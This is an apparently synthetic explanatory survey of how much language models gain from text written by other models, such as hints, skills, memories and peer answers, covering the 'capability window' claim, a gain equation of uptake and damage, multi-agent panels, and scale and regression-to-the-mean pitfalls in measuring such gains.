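# The capability window in which a model benefits from another model's outputs

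## What it means for one model to benefit from another's output

Language models often work from text that a different model wrote. For example, one model may carry out a plan that another drafted, or an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) may start a job with notes from another agent's earlier runs. How much this text helps depends partly on the model that reads it. A recurring claim is that models of moderate ability benefit most, because strong models have little left to gain and weak ones cannot use the help.

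Suppose 100 problems each ask for every whole-number solution of an equation. A model writes one hint for the whole set, which is to compare the remainders of both sides when divided by 4 before trying to factor. Three other models each attempt the problems twice, once without the hint and once with it in the prompt. The scores in the table are invented for illustration.

| Model | Solved without the hint | Solved with the hint | Difference |
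|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Middling | 45 | 63 | +18 |
| Strong | 92 | 94 | +2 |

The weak model repeats the hint and then gets the remainders wrong. The middling model can do the arithmetic but seldom starts there, so the hint supplies the missing step. The strong model tries remainders even without the hint. The middling model therefore gains the most, but the strong model still scores highest. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), which gave models of different sizes increasingly large portions of a worked solution, similarly reports that larger models generally stay ahead at every hint level.

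### Measuring the gain

The model that reads the hint, and whose answers count, is the receiver. The provider is the model or other source that produced the hint. The hint itself is the artefact, a word that also covers explanations, retrieved passages, memory notes, reasoning traces (the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer) and skills (written procedures that guide an agent through a kind of task). The receiver's score without the artefact is its unaided score. For a receiver M and an artefact a,

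gain(M, a) = score of M with a − score of M without a

in percentage points unless stated otherwise. The middling model above has an unaided score of 45 and a gain of 18.

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this subtraction to skills, using tasks that were not used to write the skill. *SePer* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a single question and a single retrieved passage. It takes the probability that the receiver answers correctly with the passage and subtracts the probability that it does so without the passage. Each probability is estimated by sampling ten answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. Comparing probabilities can show that a passage helped partially, which marking a single answer right or wrong would miss.

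The measured benefit depends on the baseline. *Preference Is Not Intervention* (Zhou, 2026) uses two. The first is the receiver's score with no document, which is compared with its score with a single document. This difference is the gain as defined here. The second is the receiver's score with a full set of retrieved documents, which is compared with its score after one is removed. If two documents in the set contain the same fact, removing either one may not change the score, so both look worthless even though each would have helped on its own.

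The receiver is tested with and without the artefact on the same tasks, using the same prompt, tools and settings. This pairing keeps differences in task difficulty from affecting the result, but it does not remove chance. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) tested one coding agent on 99 bug-fixing tasks with and without a memory of past runs, and repeated the test three times. In 20 of the 297 pairs of runs, the agent fixed the bug only with the memory, and in 12 it did so only without it, a net gain of 8 pairs, or 2.7 points. Without the memory, the number of bugs fixed varied between 23 and 26 per repetition, so a gain of that size is hard to tell from noise, and it was not statistically significant. Many comparisons between receivers depend on gains of a few points, often from a single run.

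An average over tasks can also hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) therefore defines the gain separately for each task, as the expected difference over repeated runs. In its example, two questions concern the same medical quantity, but one asks for a definition and the other for a unit conversion. A calculator skill may help only with the conversion.

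Comparing receivers also requires that they all read the same text. In the main experiments of Huang and colleagues, each receiver gets a skill distilled from its own earlier attempts, so a difference in gain between two receivers could come from either their ability or the skill. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues ran a smaller test in which six receivers got the same two skill texts. *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) meets this requirement throughout. Each provider writes one reasoning trace per question, without information about who will read it, and all seven receivers get that trace unchanged.

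In all of these set-ups, the receiver reads the artefact in its context during the task, and its weights do not change. The window claim examined here does not extend to distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that a distillation corpus is large enough to dilute one bad trace and that developers can filter it beforehand. Neither protection applies when a receiver reads a single trace in its prompt.

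### Why score text by its effect on a receiver

In a test by Huang and colleagues, reading an artefact to judge its quality did not reliably predict how much it would help the receiver. They showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills written for the same receiver and domain and asked which would perform better. It chose correctly on 46.4% of 151 pairs, about the rate expected by chance. On pairs whose gains differed by five points or more, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so it usually preferred the skill that worked worse. Its accuracy rose to 73.8% when it was given a list of criteria, but Huang and colleagues had derived those criteria from gains they measured by running the receivers, apparently on overlapping pairs.

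Retrieval research has a similar problem with relevance. Traditional measures grade a passage against the question and ignore who will read it. Dai and colleagues argue that a relevant and correct passage can still add nothing if it states a widely known fact, because the receiver could already answer the question. By their definition, the passage has zero utility for that receiver but may have high utility for one that lacks the fact.

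Researchers measure whether reasoning traces help other models partly for the sake of oversight. Training rewards reasoning models mainly for the final answer, and a trace that leads its own model to the right answer may skip steps that a weaker model would need to check the work. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer opening portions of traces from 12 reasoning models and recorded how often the small models reached the correct answer. Scores from reward models, which developers train to grade outputs, were almost unrelated to this measure. The paper reports the small models' accuracy with the trace, rather than the gain over their unaided accuracy. This doesn't affect the ranking of the 12 reasoning models, because the comparison includes only problems that all 12 solved, and subtracting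 a small model's unaided accuracy would lower every figure by the same amount. The subtraction is necessary, however, when comparing the small models with each other.

When an artefact is scored by its effect, its score depends on which model receives it. Huang and colleagues gave one fixed skill to six receivers, and the gain ranged from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. In *SkillNEO* (2026), skills developed with one model were given unchanged to two others, and six tasks improved for both receivers while another 14 improved for only one. Zhou gave the same documents to nine receivers and compared the receivers in pairs. When a document affected both receivers in a pair, it helped one and hurt the other in 33% of cases. Hints that a provider has tested on only one model may therefore harm another.

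Some rankings of providers hold across receivers. Roytburg and colleagues found that their two small receivers ranked the 12 providers in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), and somewhat stronger receivers broadly agreed. Aggarwal and colleagues ranked providers by how well their traces repaired a receiver's errors, and found an average correlation of only 0.13 among seven receivers. This gap can hardly come from the studies' different correlation measures, and more likely comes from their choice of providers. Aggarwal and colleagues had only four, which differed by just six points in how many errors they repaired on grade-school arithmetic, so small disturbances could change their order. Roytburg and colleagues' 12 providers wrote very different traces, some averaging eight times the length of others.

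A developer cannot tell whether to give a receiver any documents just from knowing which ones are more useful to it, even if that ranking is stable. Two receivers can rank six documents in the same order while one benefits from all six and the other does worse with the bottom two. Zhou found that receivers' preferences among documents carried over well to new questions, but that the pattern of help and harm carried over poorly in open-ended question answering.

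### The window claim and its rivals

If the gain depends on the receiver, it may depend on the receiver's ability in some regular way. The window claim proposes one such regularity. It holds the artefact and the tasks fixed, lets ability vary across receivers, and combines two separate claims:

1. Above some level of ability, the gain falls as ability rises.
2. Below some level of ability, the gain falls as ability drops.

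The capability window is the range in between, where the gain is larger than on either side. The two claims need separate evidence because they involve different causes. The first depends on headroom, the share of tasks the receiver fails unaided, and the second on uptake, the chance that the artefact turns such a failure into a success. Neither claim requires any model to do worse with the artefact. In the opening example, the strong model gains two points and the middling model gains 18, which is enough to support the first claim.

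Published accounts differ on how a model's capability affects the benefit. Dai and colleagues write that medium-size models benefit most from retrieved passages, and suggest that these models know less than larger ones and absorb new information better than smaller ones. Chen and colleagues describe a memory that helps agents of middling capability but harms the strongest ones. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) hypothesizes that detailed constraints in a prompt help GPT-4o-mini moderately, help GPT-4o most, and harm GPT-5. It has only one model at each level, so a peculiarity of GPT-4o could be mistaken for a property of middling models. Its constraints were also prompt instructions rather than another model's output.

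There are three alternatives to the window account. If the first claim holds and the second fails, the weakest receivers gain most. We would expect this if help simply filled gaps, since the weakest receivers have the most. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes the expectation that memory would help every model roughly in proportion to its headroom, then replaces it with the view that the best amount of memory depends on the model's capability.

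If the second claim holds and the first fails, the strongest receivers gain the most, because the models that are best at the task are also best at using help. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) found this pattern in scientific idea generation, with a correlation of 0.69 between ability and gain across 28 models. The help there was access to tools, so the result shows that the pattern can occur, but not that another model's text produces it.

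On the remaining account, a model's gain depends on how well it fits the particular artefact, or on some trait that benchmark scores do not track, rather than on its ability. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no reliable effect of skills in compact, frontier or explicit-reasoning models. Within the compact group, however, one skill raised one model's score by 7.1 points and lowered another's by 5.4. The null result does not establish that gains are unrelated to ability, because a small sample can miss a real trend. But a difference of more than 12 points between two models of the same class makes class a poor guide to how a skill will affect either.

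Telling these accounts apart requires receivers of at least three levels of ability, spanning both sides of the peak. The same window can make the weakest receivers gain most in a study where all of them are above the peak, and the strongest gain most in a study where all of them are below it. Chance variation in scores can also bias the results if a study uses the unaided score both to rank the receivers and to compute their gains. Suppose the middling model has a lucky unaided run and scores 49 instead of 45. It then looks four points abler, and its gain shrinks from 18 to 14. An unlucky run has the opposite effect, so over many receivers this variation alone tilts the results towards larger gains for weaker models. *AgentIdeaBench* guarded against this by measuring ability on one half of its scientific subfields and the gain on the other half, and the correlation held.

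## Room to improve and the ability to use help

A single equation gives the gain in terms of headroom, uptake and damage, where damage covers the tasks on which an artefact does harm. Different values of these three quantities produce either a window or one of the alternatives to it.

### The gain equation

Let a be the receiver's unaided score, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, so that its headroom is 1 − a, and let w be its uptake, the share of its failures that the artefact repairs. Damage, q, is the probability that the receiver fails a task with the artefact when it solved the same task unaided. As a share of all tasks, the receiver wins (1 − a)w and loses aq, so

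gain = (1 − a)w − aq

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) stresses that this equation is exact and requires no assumption about how models behave. It holds for any receiver, as long as the experimenter uses the same tasks and the same right-or-wrong marking both times. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applies it to models that revise their own answers, and calls the two rates recovery and harm.

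Total scores do not reveal uptake and damage separately. Reitich reworks a published test in which GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 arithmetic problems and went from 191 correct to 183. It may have repaired none of its nine original errors and spoiled eight correct answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17. The totals are therefore compatible with any uptake from 0 to 100%, and only a record of each task under both conditions can determine the actual figure.

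The next table works through the equation for three invented receivers with equal damage. Wins, losses and gains are in percentage points.

| Receiver | a | w | q | Won | Lost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 7.2 | 0.5 | +6.7 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 25.0 | 2.5 | +22.5 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

The weak receiver fails 90 of 100 tasks and repairs about seven of those failures. The strong receiver has the highest uptake but only ten failures to repair, and its losses cancel most of its repairs. The middling receiver gains the most because it has many failures and repairs half of them.

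If uptake is instead 0.5 for all three receivers, the gains become +44.5, +22.5 and +0.5 points, so the weakest receiver gains most and there is no window. If the strong receiver's damage also doubles to 0.10, its gain falls to −4.0 points, even though it still repairs half of its failures.

The artefact raises the score only if w exceeds q × a/(1 − a). Reitich points out that this requirement grows quickly as the unaided score rises. At 75%, uptake must be more than three times the damage, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times. Since uptake cannot exceed 100%, a receiver at 95% loses overall whenever damage is above about 5.3%.

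Two of Zhang's results show how room to improve affects real models. Both models reconsidered their answers without new information, and both repaired 35.0% of their errors. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% accuracy on grade-school arithmetic and gained 25.5 points, although it changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% on yes-or-no reading questions and lost 1.1 points, although it changed only 5.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The tasks differ, so this is not a clean comparison of receivers, but because the repair rates were equal, the sign of the change depended on how many errors there were to repair.

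### How fast uptake must rise

For the gain to rise with ability, abler receivers must have higher uptake, and by a sufficient margin. Suppose that damage is the same for every receiver and that uptake changes smoothly with the unaided score, with slope w′. Differentiating the gain equation with respect to a gives (1 − a)w′ − w − q, so the gain rises with ability only where

(1 − a)w′ > w + q

The left side is the gain from using the artefact better on tasks the receiver still fails. The right side is the loss from having fewer such tasks. Each extra task the receiver solves alone is one that the artefact would have helped it solve with probability w and now causes it to fail with probability q.

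If uptake is constant, the left side is zero and the condition never holds. The gain then falls in a straight line, from w for a receiver that solves nothing to −q for one that solves everything. Even if uptake rises, it may rise too slowly to meet the condition. For every 10 points of unaided score, uptake must rise by more than 1.4 points at the weak receiver's values in the table, and by more than 11 at the middling receiver's. At the strong receiver's values it must rise by more than 65 points, but it is only 40 points below 100%.

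Between the weak and middling receivers, uptake rises 42 points while the unaided score rises 40. If uptake rises at a steady rate, the gain peaks at an unaided score of about 49%, so a study whose best receiver solves only half the tasks unaided could miss the decline past the peak. If uptake is 2%, 20% and 60% at unaided scores of 10%, 30% and 50%, and damage stays at 5%, the gains are 1.3, 12.5 and 27.5 points, and the strongest receiver gains most.

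All three patterns follow from the same equation and differ mainly in how uptake varies with ability. The falling side requires few assumptions about the receivers, since no score can exceed 100%. The rising side requires evidence that weak receivers repair a much smaller fraction of their failures than middling ones do.

### What a second attempt achieves without help

Uptake is harder to measure than the definition suggests, because a model that fails a task sometimes succeeds on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two runs of one coding model gave different results on 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%, even though both used temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the output. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent set-up ten times on 500 bug-fixing tasks. The best and worst runs of the same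 set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. These figures imply that four unaided retries would solve about 28% of the tasks it failed the first time.

Random changes of this kind can make uptake seem to rise steeply with ability, as the window claim requires, even when the artefact is useless. Suppose an artefact has no effect, and between two runs 5 tasks in every 100 go from failure to success while another 5 go the other way, so the gain is zero. A receiver with an unaided score of 10% then appears to have an uptake of 5.6% (5 of its 90 failures) and a damage of 50% (5 of its 10 successes). For a receiver at 90%, the two figures swap, and its apparent uptake is 50%.

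The remedy is to run each receiver a second time without the artefact and measure the same two rates, w₀ and q₀. The gain beyond a second attempt is then

(1 − a)(w − w₀) − a(q − q₀)

When the receiver starts each task afresh, random changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong balance on average. Subtracting them corrects the estimates of uptake and damage but doesn't change the expected gain. The gain also needs correcting when an experiment retries only the failures, or when the receiver revises an earlier answer.

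*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) gave an agent another try at 181 failed repairs of Python bugs. A plain retry fixed 29.8% of them, and adding the history of the failed attempt raised this by 9.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Without the plain retry as a control, the full 39% or so might have been attributed to memory. *VRL-Bench* (2026) compared retries without memory to three methods of writing lessons from failed attempts. None of the methods beat the plain retry in all six combinations of model and environment.

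Measuring damage requires the same control. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs, all of which already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them (7.8%) with no outside material and 100 (28.0%) when it also saw text from another model. Revision alone therefore accounts for 7.8 of those 28.0 points.

Each receiver needs its own control, because models may differ in how often they correct their errors without help. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked three older models to check their own wrong answers to arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest, corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. However, DeepSeek-Chat had only 30 errors to correct and the confidence intervals overlap, so the ordering is uncertain.

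### Peer answers in three-agent panels

Uptake also depends on the provider, since a receiver can't copy a right answer from a wrong solution. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 and Mistral each gave the other worked solutions to the same 500 arithmetic problems. Llama solved 83.8% unaided and Mistral 34.6%. Mistral rose to 85.2% with Llama's solutions, repairing 263 of its 327 errors and spoiling 10 correct answers. Llama fell to 67.4% with Mistral's solutions, repairing 32 of its 81 errors and spoiling 114 correct answers. The weaker receiver had about twice the uptake (80% against 40%), but also the better provider. Headroom still mattered a great deal. If Llama had started from Mistral's unaided score with the same uptake and damage rates, the equation gives a gain of 16.4 points instead of the 16.4-point loss.

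*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) separates the provider's contribution from the receiver's. In each panel, three models answer a problem alone, then each reads the other two complete responses and answers again, for up to four rounds of revision. The main results come from the first revision. Each pairing has three panels, one with three copies of the receiver, one with three copies of the provider, and a mixed panel with two copies of the receiver and one of the provider. The gain is the receivers' improvement in the mixed panel minus their improvement in the all-receiver panel, so it excludes what a receiver achieves by revising without another model's help.

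The main analysis covers nine directions, each a combination of receiver, provider and task. Six use 262 of the harder problems from a competition mathematics benchmark, and three use grade-school arithmetic. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two pairs of models are tested in both orders, with each model as the receiver once. Most directions have three runs, but the one with the smallest models has a single run on 100 problems.

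Nilayam and colleagues describe each direction with two numbers. The provider's advantage is its unaided score minus the receiver's. Reception is the probability that the receiver ends with a right answer, given that it began with a wrong one and the provider began with a right one. Unlike uptake, reception excludes cases where both began with wrong answers.

An idealised case shows why these two numbers might predict the gain. Suppose that the provider solves everything the receiver solves, plus some further problems. Those further problems, as a share of the total, equal the advantage. The receiver then solves a fraction of them equal to its reception, so if nothing else changes,

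gain ≈ advantage × reception

In the gain equation, damage here is zero and uptake is advantage × reception ÷ headroom, so the headroom cancels out and the gain is advantage × reception. The gain is therefore limited by the distance to the provider's score, which is often much shorter than the distance to 100%. If one provider with an unaided score of b helps many receivers with the same reception, the gain is largest for the weakest receiver and shrinks to zero for a receiver that also scores b. For the gain to rise with ability, reception ρ must rise fast enough that (b − a)ρ′ > ρ, which is the earlier condition with no damage and the provider's score in place of a perfect one.

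The table lists the nine directions by the receiver's unaided score. Names such as 7B give a model's size in billions of parameters. Net uptake is the share of errors that receivers repaired in the mixed panel minus the share they repaired among copies of themselves. Scores, uptake and reception are percentages, while advantage and gain are in points.

| Receiver | Provider | Task | Unaided score | Advantage | Net uptake | Reception | Gain |
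|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | Arithmetic | 37.7 | +23.3 | 6.3 | 17.9 | +5.0 |
| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | Competition | 44.2 | +36.0 | 48.4 | 71.0 | +28.2 |
| Qwen-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | Competition | 66.5 | +14.7 | 32.5 | 63.0 | +11.1 |
| Gemma-12B | Qwen-7B | Competition | 67.8 | −9.7 | 4.7 | 14.7 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash | Competition | 75.9 | +3.5 | 15.2 | 83.3 | +4.8 |
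| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Competition | 75.9 | +4.3 | 15.1 | 83.1 | +4.8 |
| Gemini Flash | GPT-4.1 | Competition | 79.4 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 32.5 | −0.1 |
| Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Arithmetic | 87.1 | +4.8 | 44.1 | 78.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | Arithmetic | 91.9 | −4.8 | 13.8 | 36.9 | +0.6 |

The average gain was 9.58 points in the six directions with a stronger provider and 0.49 in the three with a weaker one. Damage stayed close to its level in the panels of copies, so almost all of the gain came from repaired errors. In the control, GPT-4.1 repaired 26.6% of its errors after reading the outputs of two copies of itself. Adding a stronger provider raised this to about 42%.

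GPT-4.1 also gained slightly more than its providers' advantage over it. This could not happen in the idealised case, but it can in practice because two models fail on different problems. In the mixed panel with Gemini Flash, for instance, only Gemini began with the right answer in 9.2% of cases, and only GPT-4.1 did in 6.5%. GPT-4.1 adopted most of Gemini's correct answers and kept most of its own.

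Across the nine directions, advantage × reception accounts for nearly all of the variation in gain, with an R² of .995 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with .776 for advantage alone. Both treat a negative advantage as zero. Including reception reduces the largest error in a predicted gain from 9.97 points to 1.07.

This fit is less impressive than it looks because, as Nilayam and colleagues caution, it is partly built into the definitions. Reception and gain both count the receivers' answers after the exchange, and in the idealised case the product equals the gain by arithmetic. The product's improvement over advantage alone also depends on a single direction, in which Llama-1B had a provider 23.3 points stronger but gained only 5.0 points. Without that 100-problem run, advantage alone fits almost as well as the product, with an R² of .9925 against .9951.

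A further test avoids some of this circularity by keeping the receiver and the task fixed. Qwen-7B, which solved 58.7% of the competition problems unaided, worked first with Gemma-12B and then with GPT-OSS-120B. The provider's advantage rose from 9.12 to 21.50 points and the gain rose from 7.89 to 16.92 points, while reception barely changed (62.16% with Gemma and 60.35% with GPT-OSS). Nilayam and colleagues predicted the gain with each provider from the reception measured with the other, using the line already fitted to the nine directions. Their predictions, 6.59 points for Gemma and 15.14 for GPT-OSS, were both slightly too low.

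The test is good evidence that a given receiver gains more from a better provider. It is weaker evidence that accounting for reception improves the prediction, because the line fitted to advantage alone gives about 13.8 and 6.2 points for the same two cases. The test can't show how reception varies with the receiver's ability, because it used only one receiver.

### Whether abler receivers use help better

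The window has a rising side only if uptake increases with ability. Reception tests this more fairly than raw uptake because it counts only the problems where the provider had a right answer to offer. Across the nine directions, reception ranged from 14.7% to 83.3%, and its correlation with headroom was −0.238 (p = .523). Abler receivers, which have less headroom, tended to have slightly higher reception, but a correlation this weak could easily be chance. Net uptake in the table does not rise with the unaided score either.

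With nine directions, only a correlation of about 0.67 or more would have been significant, so a moderate relation is still possible. The slight trend comes from Llama-1B. Without that model, the correlation with headroom changes sign, to +0.113.

From top to bottom, the gains in the table look like a window with a peak at Llama-70B, but the only receiver below that peak, Llama-1B, had a different provider and an easier task. Llama-1B did fail to use most of the help on offer, as the window claim predicts for a weak receiver. It began with a wrong answer in 56 cases where Gemma-2B had the right one, and it ended with the right answer in only 17.9% of them. But Gemma-12B, a far stronger receiver, had an even lower reception.

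The provider and the task may explain much of the variation in reception. Reception was between 63% and 83% in five of the six directions with a stronger provider, and below 37% in all three with a weaker one. It also varied by task for the same two models. Gemma-12B accepted few of Qwen-7B's correct answers in competition mathematics, but Nilayam and colleagues found 62.5% reception when they paired the models again on 300 questions that require combining several facts. Qwen-7B was 10.8 points weaker than Gemma on those questions, and extra damage almost cancelled the extra errors that Gemma repaired, leaving a gain of only 1.17 points with a confidence interval that included zero.

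Uptake and reception have a further drawback as measures of the ability to use help, because each receiver's rate covers a different set of tasks. Suppose there are 50 easy and 50 hard problems. A weak receiver fails all of them, then uses an artefact to repair 80% of the easy failures and 20% of the hard ones, for an uptake of 50%. A strong receiver fails only the hard problems and repairs 30% of them. Its uptake is lower, even though it uses the artefact better on the hard problems. Reitich found that the mix of difficulty matters in practice. When he predicted scores for arithmetic problems of a single difficulty level, rates averaged over all levels gave about twice the error of rates measured at each level. Reception could therefore appear unrelated to ability even if stronger and weaker receivers differ in how well they use help on the same tasks.

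Some of the variation between receivers has little to do with size. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. After answering, each model saw six simulated peers that all chose the correct option and gave no reasons. Gemma-2-9B corrected 5.0% of its errors, Mistral-7B 39.9%, Llama-3.1-8B 59.0% and Qwen2.5-7B 98.2%. All four received the same kind of message, so the provider cannot explain the spread. Because the messages contained only the answer, these rates may reflect how readily a model gives up its own choice more than how well it can use help. The same doubt applies to the panels, because a receiver that sees a complete solution may only have to copy the result, while one that sees a hint still has to work out the answer.

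## When the scoring scale alone produces a window

Uptake, measured as a gain in percentage points, can peak at moderate ability even when every receiver gets the same help from an artefact. A score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so the same help changes it a lot in the middle of the range and very little near either end.

### Equal help, unequal gains

"The same help" needs a scale without end points. One such scale starts from the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A receiver that solves 50% of tasks has odds of 1, and one that solves 95% has odds of 19. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

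logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% is 0 logits, 95% is about +2.94 and 5% is about −2.94. Adding one logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.72. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which examines how language models degrade under growing load, uses logits because separate influences add up on this scale.

Suppose an artefact raises every receiver's score by one logit. A receiver at 5% rises to 12.5%, one at 50% rises to 73.1%, and one at 95% rises to 98.1%. The gains are 7.5, 23.1 and 3.1 percentage points, which look like a capability window.

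Plotted against logits, the percentage score is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50%. A one-logit step adds the most points when it is centred there, running from −0.5 to +0.5. A receiver that scores about 38% unaided therefore gains the most, 24.5 points. For a step of d logits, the best starting point is −d/2, so a more helpful artefact moves the peak gain towards weaker receivers. The peak is at an unaided score of 27% with two logits of help and 18% with three.

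If the artefact does no damage, the three receivers' uptakes are 7.9%, 46.2% and 62.0%. Equal help in logits produces the rising uptake that a window requires, so rising uptake alone cannot show that more capable receivers use help better. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of networks, calls such a difference mechanical because it comes only from the curve and the starting points.

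These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard for a given receiver. A receiver also scores 50% if it has a 95% chance of succeeding on half the tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. One logit of help on every task then raises its score by only 5.3 points, so two receivers with the same unaided score can gain very different amounts from equal help.

### Points, headroom and logits

The next table compares three measures of gain. The first three rows show the equal-help example, and the last three show the invented receivers used to introduce the window claim.

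| Receiver | Unaided score | Score with artefact | Points gained | Headroom closed | Logits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal help, weak | 5.0 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 7.9% | 1.00 |
| Equal help, middling | 50.0 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 46.2% | 1.00 |
| Equal help, strong | 95.0 | 98.1 | 3.1 | 62.0% | 1.00 |
| Equation hint, weak | 10 | 14 | 4 | 4.4% | 0.38 |
| Equation hint, middling | 45 | 63 | 18 | 32.7% | 0.73 |
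| Equation hint, strong | 92 | 94 | 2 | 25.0% | 0.31 |

With equal help, the middling receiver gains the most points, the strong receiver closes the largest share of its gap to the maximum score, and all receivers gain the same amount in logits. With the equation hint, the middling receiver gains the most on all three measures, so its lead does not depend on which one is used.

A gain in points is the number of additional tasks the receiver will solve in every 100. The share of headroom closed is the fraction of its failures that disappears, after subtracting any new ones. Physics teachers call this share the normalised gain, which *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) defines as the rise in a class's score divided by the distance from its starting score to 100%. *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests agents with and without written skills, reports the normalised gain alongside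 the pass rate.

Richard Hake introduced the normalised gain because classes with high starting scores had little room to improve. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) objects that the measure overcorrects and favours classes that start high. The equal-help rows show the same bias. The measure is also unstable near the ceiling, since a receiver that solves 98 of 100 tasks gets a normalised gain of one half by solving one more.

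Logit gains show whether the artefact multiplied every receiver's odds by the same factor. They are undefined for a receiver that solves nothing or everything, and there is no special reason to treat the logit scale as the true scale of ability. In psychology, Loftus (1978) argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that a difference between two changes in response probability may vanish or reverse on the scale of the underlying process. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that some order-preserving change of scale can always remove such a difference unless the results cross over.

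For receivers, this means that if all of them gain and none overtakes another, some rescaling makes their gains equal. Even the equation hint's gains become equal if the ranges from 10 to 14 and from 92 to 94 are stretched until each is as long as the range from 45 to 63. But no rescaling can remove a window in which the middling receiver improves while the strong one gets worse, or in which the middling receiver overtakes the strong one.

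The choice of scale matters in real data too. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 842 tasks with and without the same written skills. Its strict score counts a task only if the agent's work meets every requirement, while its loose score is the average share of requirements met. Skills raised the strict score by 19.2 points for Opus 4.8, the strongest model, and by 5.8 points for Haiku 4.5, one of the two weakest. Li and colleagues conclude that top models are far more effective at turning guidance into complete success.

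In logits, the eight strict gains range from 0.69 to 1.00 with no clear order, and Qwen3.5-397B, which had the lowest unaided score, gained the most. If every model had gained the average 0.83 logits, Opus would have gained about 17 points and Haiku 7.5, because all eight unaided scores are below the peak. The loose gains are instead nearly flat in points, at 5.1 to 7.4, but rise in logits from about 0.25 for the two weakest models to 0.44 for the two strongest.

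All-or-nothing marking can itself create a gap in measured gains between strong and weak receivers. Opus's loose score rose from 79.8% to 85.7%, and Haiku's rose by almost as much, from 64.3% to 70.0%. If each task had seven independent requirements, these increases would raise the chance of meeting all seven by 13.3 percentage points for Opus but only 3.7 for Haiku.

### Why gains fall with the unaided score even by chance

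A common test for the falling side correlates each receiver's gain with its unaided score. Luck in the unaided run biases this test because it can make weaker receivers seem to gain more, and this alone can produce a large negative correlation.

Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level and the Modulatory*, demonstrate this problem for brain-stimulation research. They drew random, unrelated scores for 50 imaginary people before and after stimulation. The first score correlated at −0.67 with the change, although the stimulation had no effect. The expected correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71, because the change is the second score minus the first and has twice the variance of the first. Grouping the people into low and high performers did not avoid the problem, because the low group still appeared to improve and the high group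 to decline.

The bias is smaller when the receivers' true scores differ more. If all receivers truly gain the same amount, a line fitted to gain against unaided score has a slope of about −k, where k is the fraction of the variance in unaided scores that comes from noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, k is 0.06, and a receiver that scores 10 points higher appears to gain 0.6 points less. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, k is 0.5, and the same 10-point difference makes the receiver appear to gain 5 points less. Comparing a few similar models on short tests is therefore especially risky.

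*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure* (Zhang and Long, 2026) found the same bias in runs from *SkillsBench*. It compared up to three runs with the skill and three without for each of 1,421 pairings of an agent set-up with a task. Where the unaided success rate was at least 80%, skills seemed to lower success by 16.1 points. On runs not used to select those cases, the drop was 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1.

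A rule that withheld skills in those cases appeared to improve the average score by 2.9 points. When Zhang and Long shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect, the same rule appeared to add 4.5 points. On held-out runs it added only 0.1. But the cases they selected because the skill had seemed harmful still lost 9.9 points on held-out runs, which may reflect real harm or problems that affected several runs at once.

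The main remedy is to measure ability and gain on separate tasks, as *AgentIdeaBench* did. This also prevents a receiver from looking more capable in general just because it happens to know the answers to the test tasks. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, caution that noise in a separate baseline pulls the correlation towards zero. The ability test should therefore be long enough to reduce that noise. In their simulations, correcting the ordinary estimate for a known amount of noise recovered the true correlation on average.

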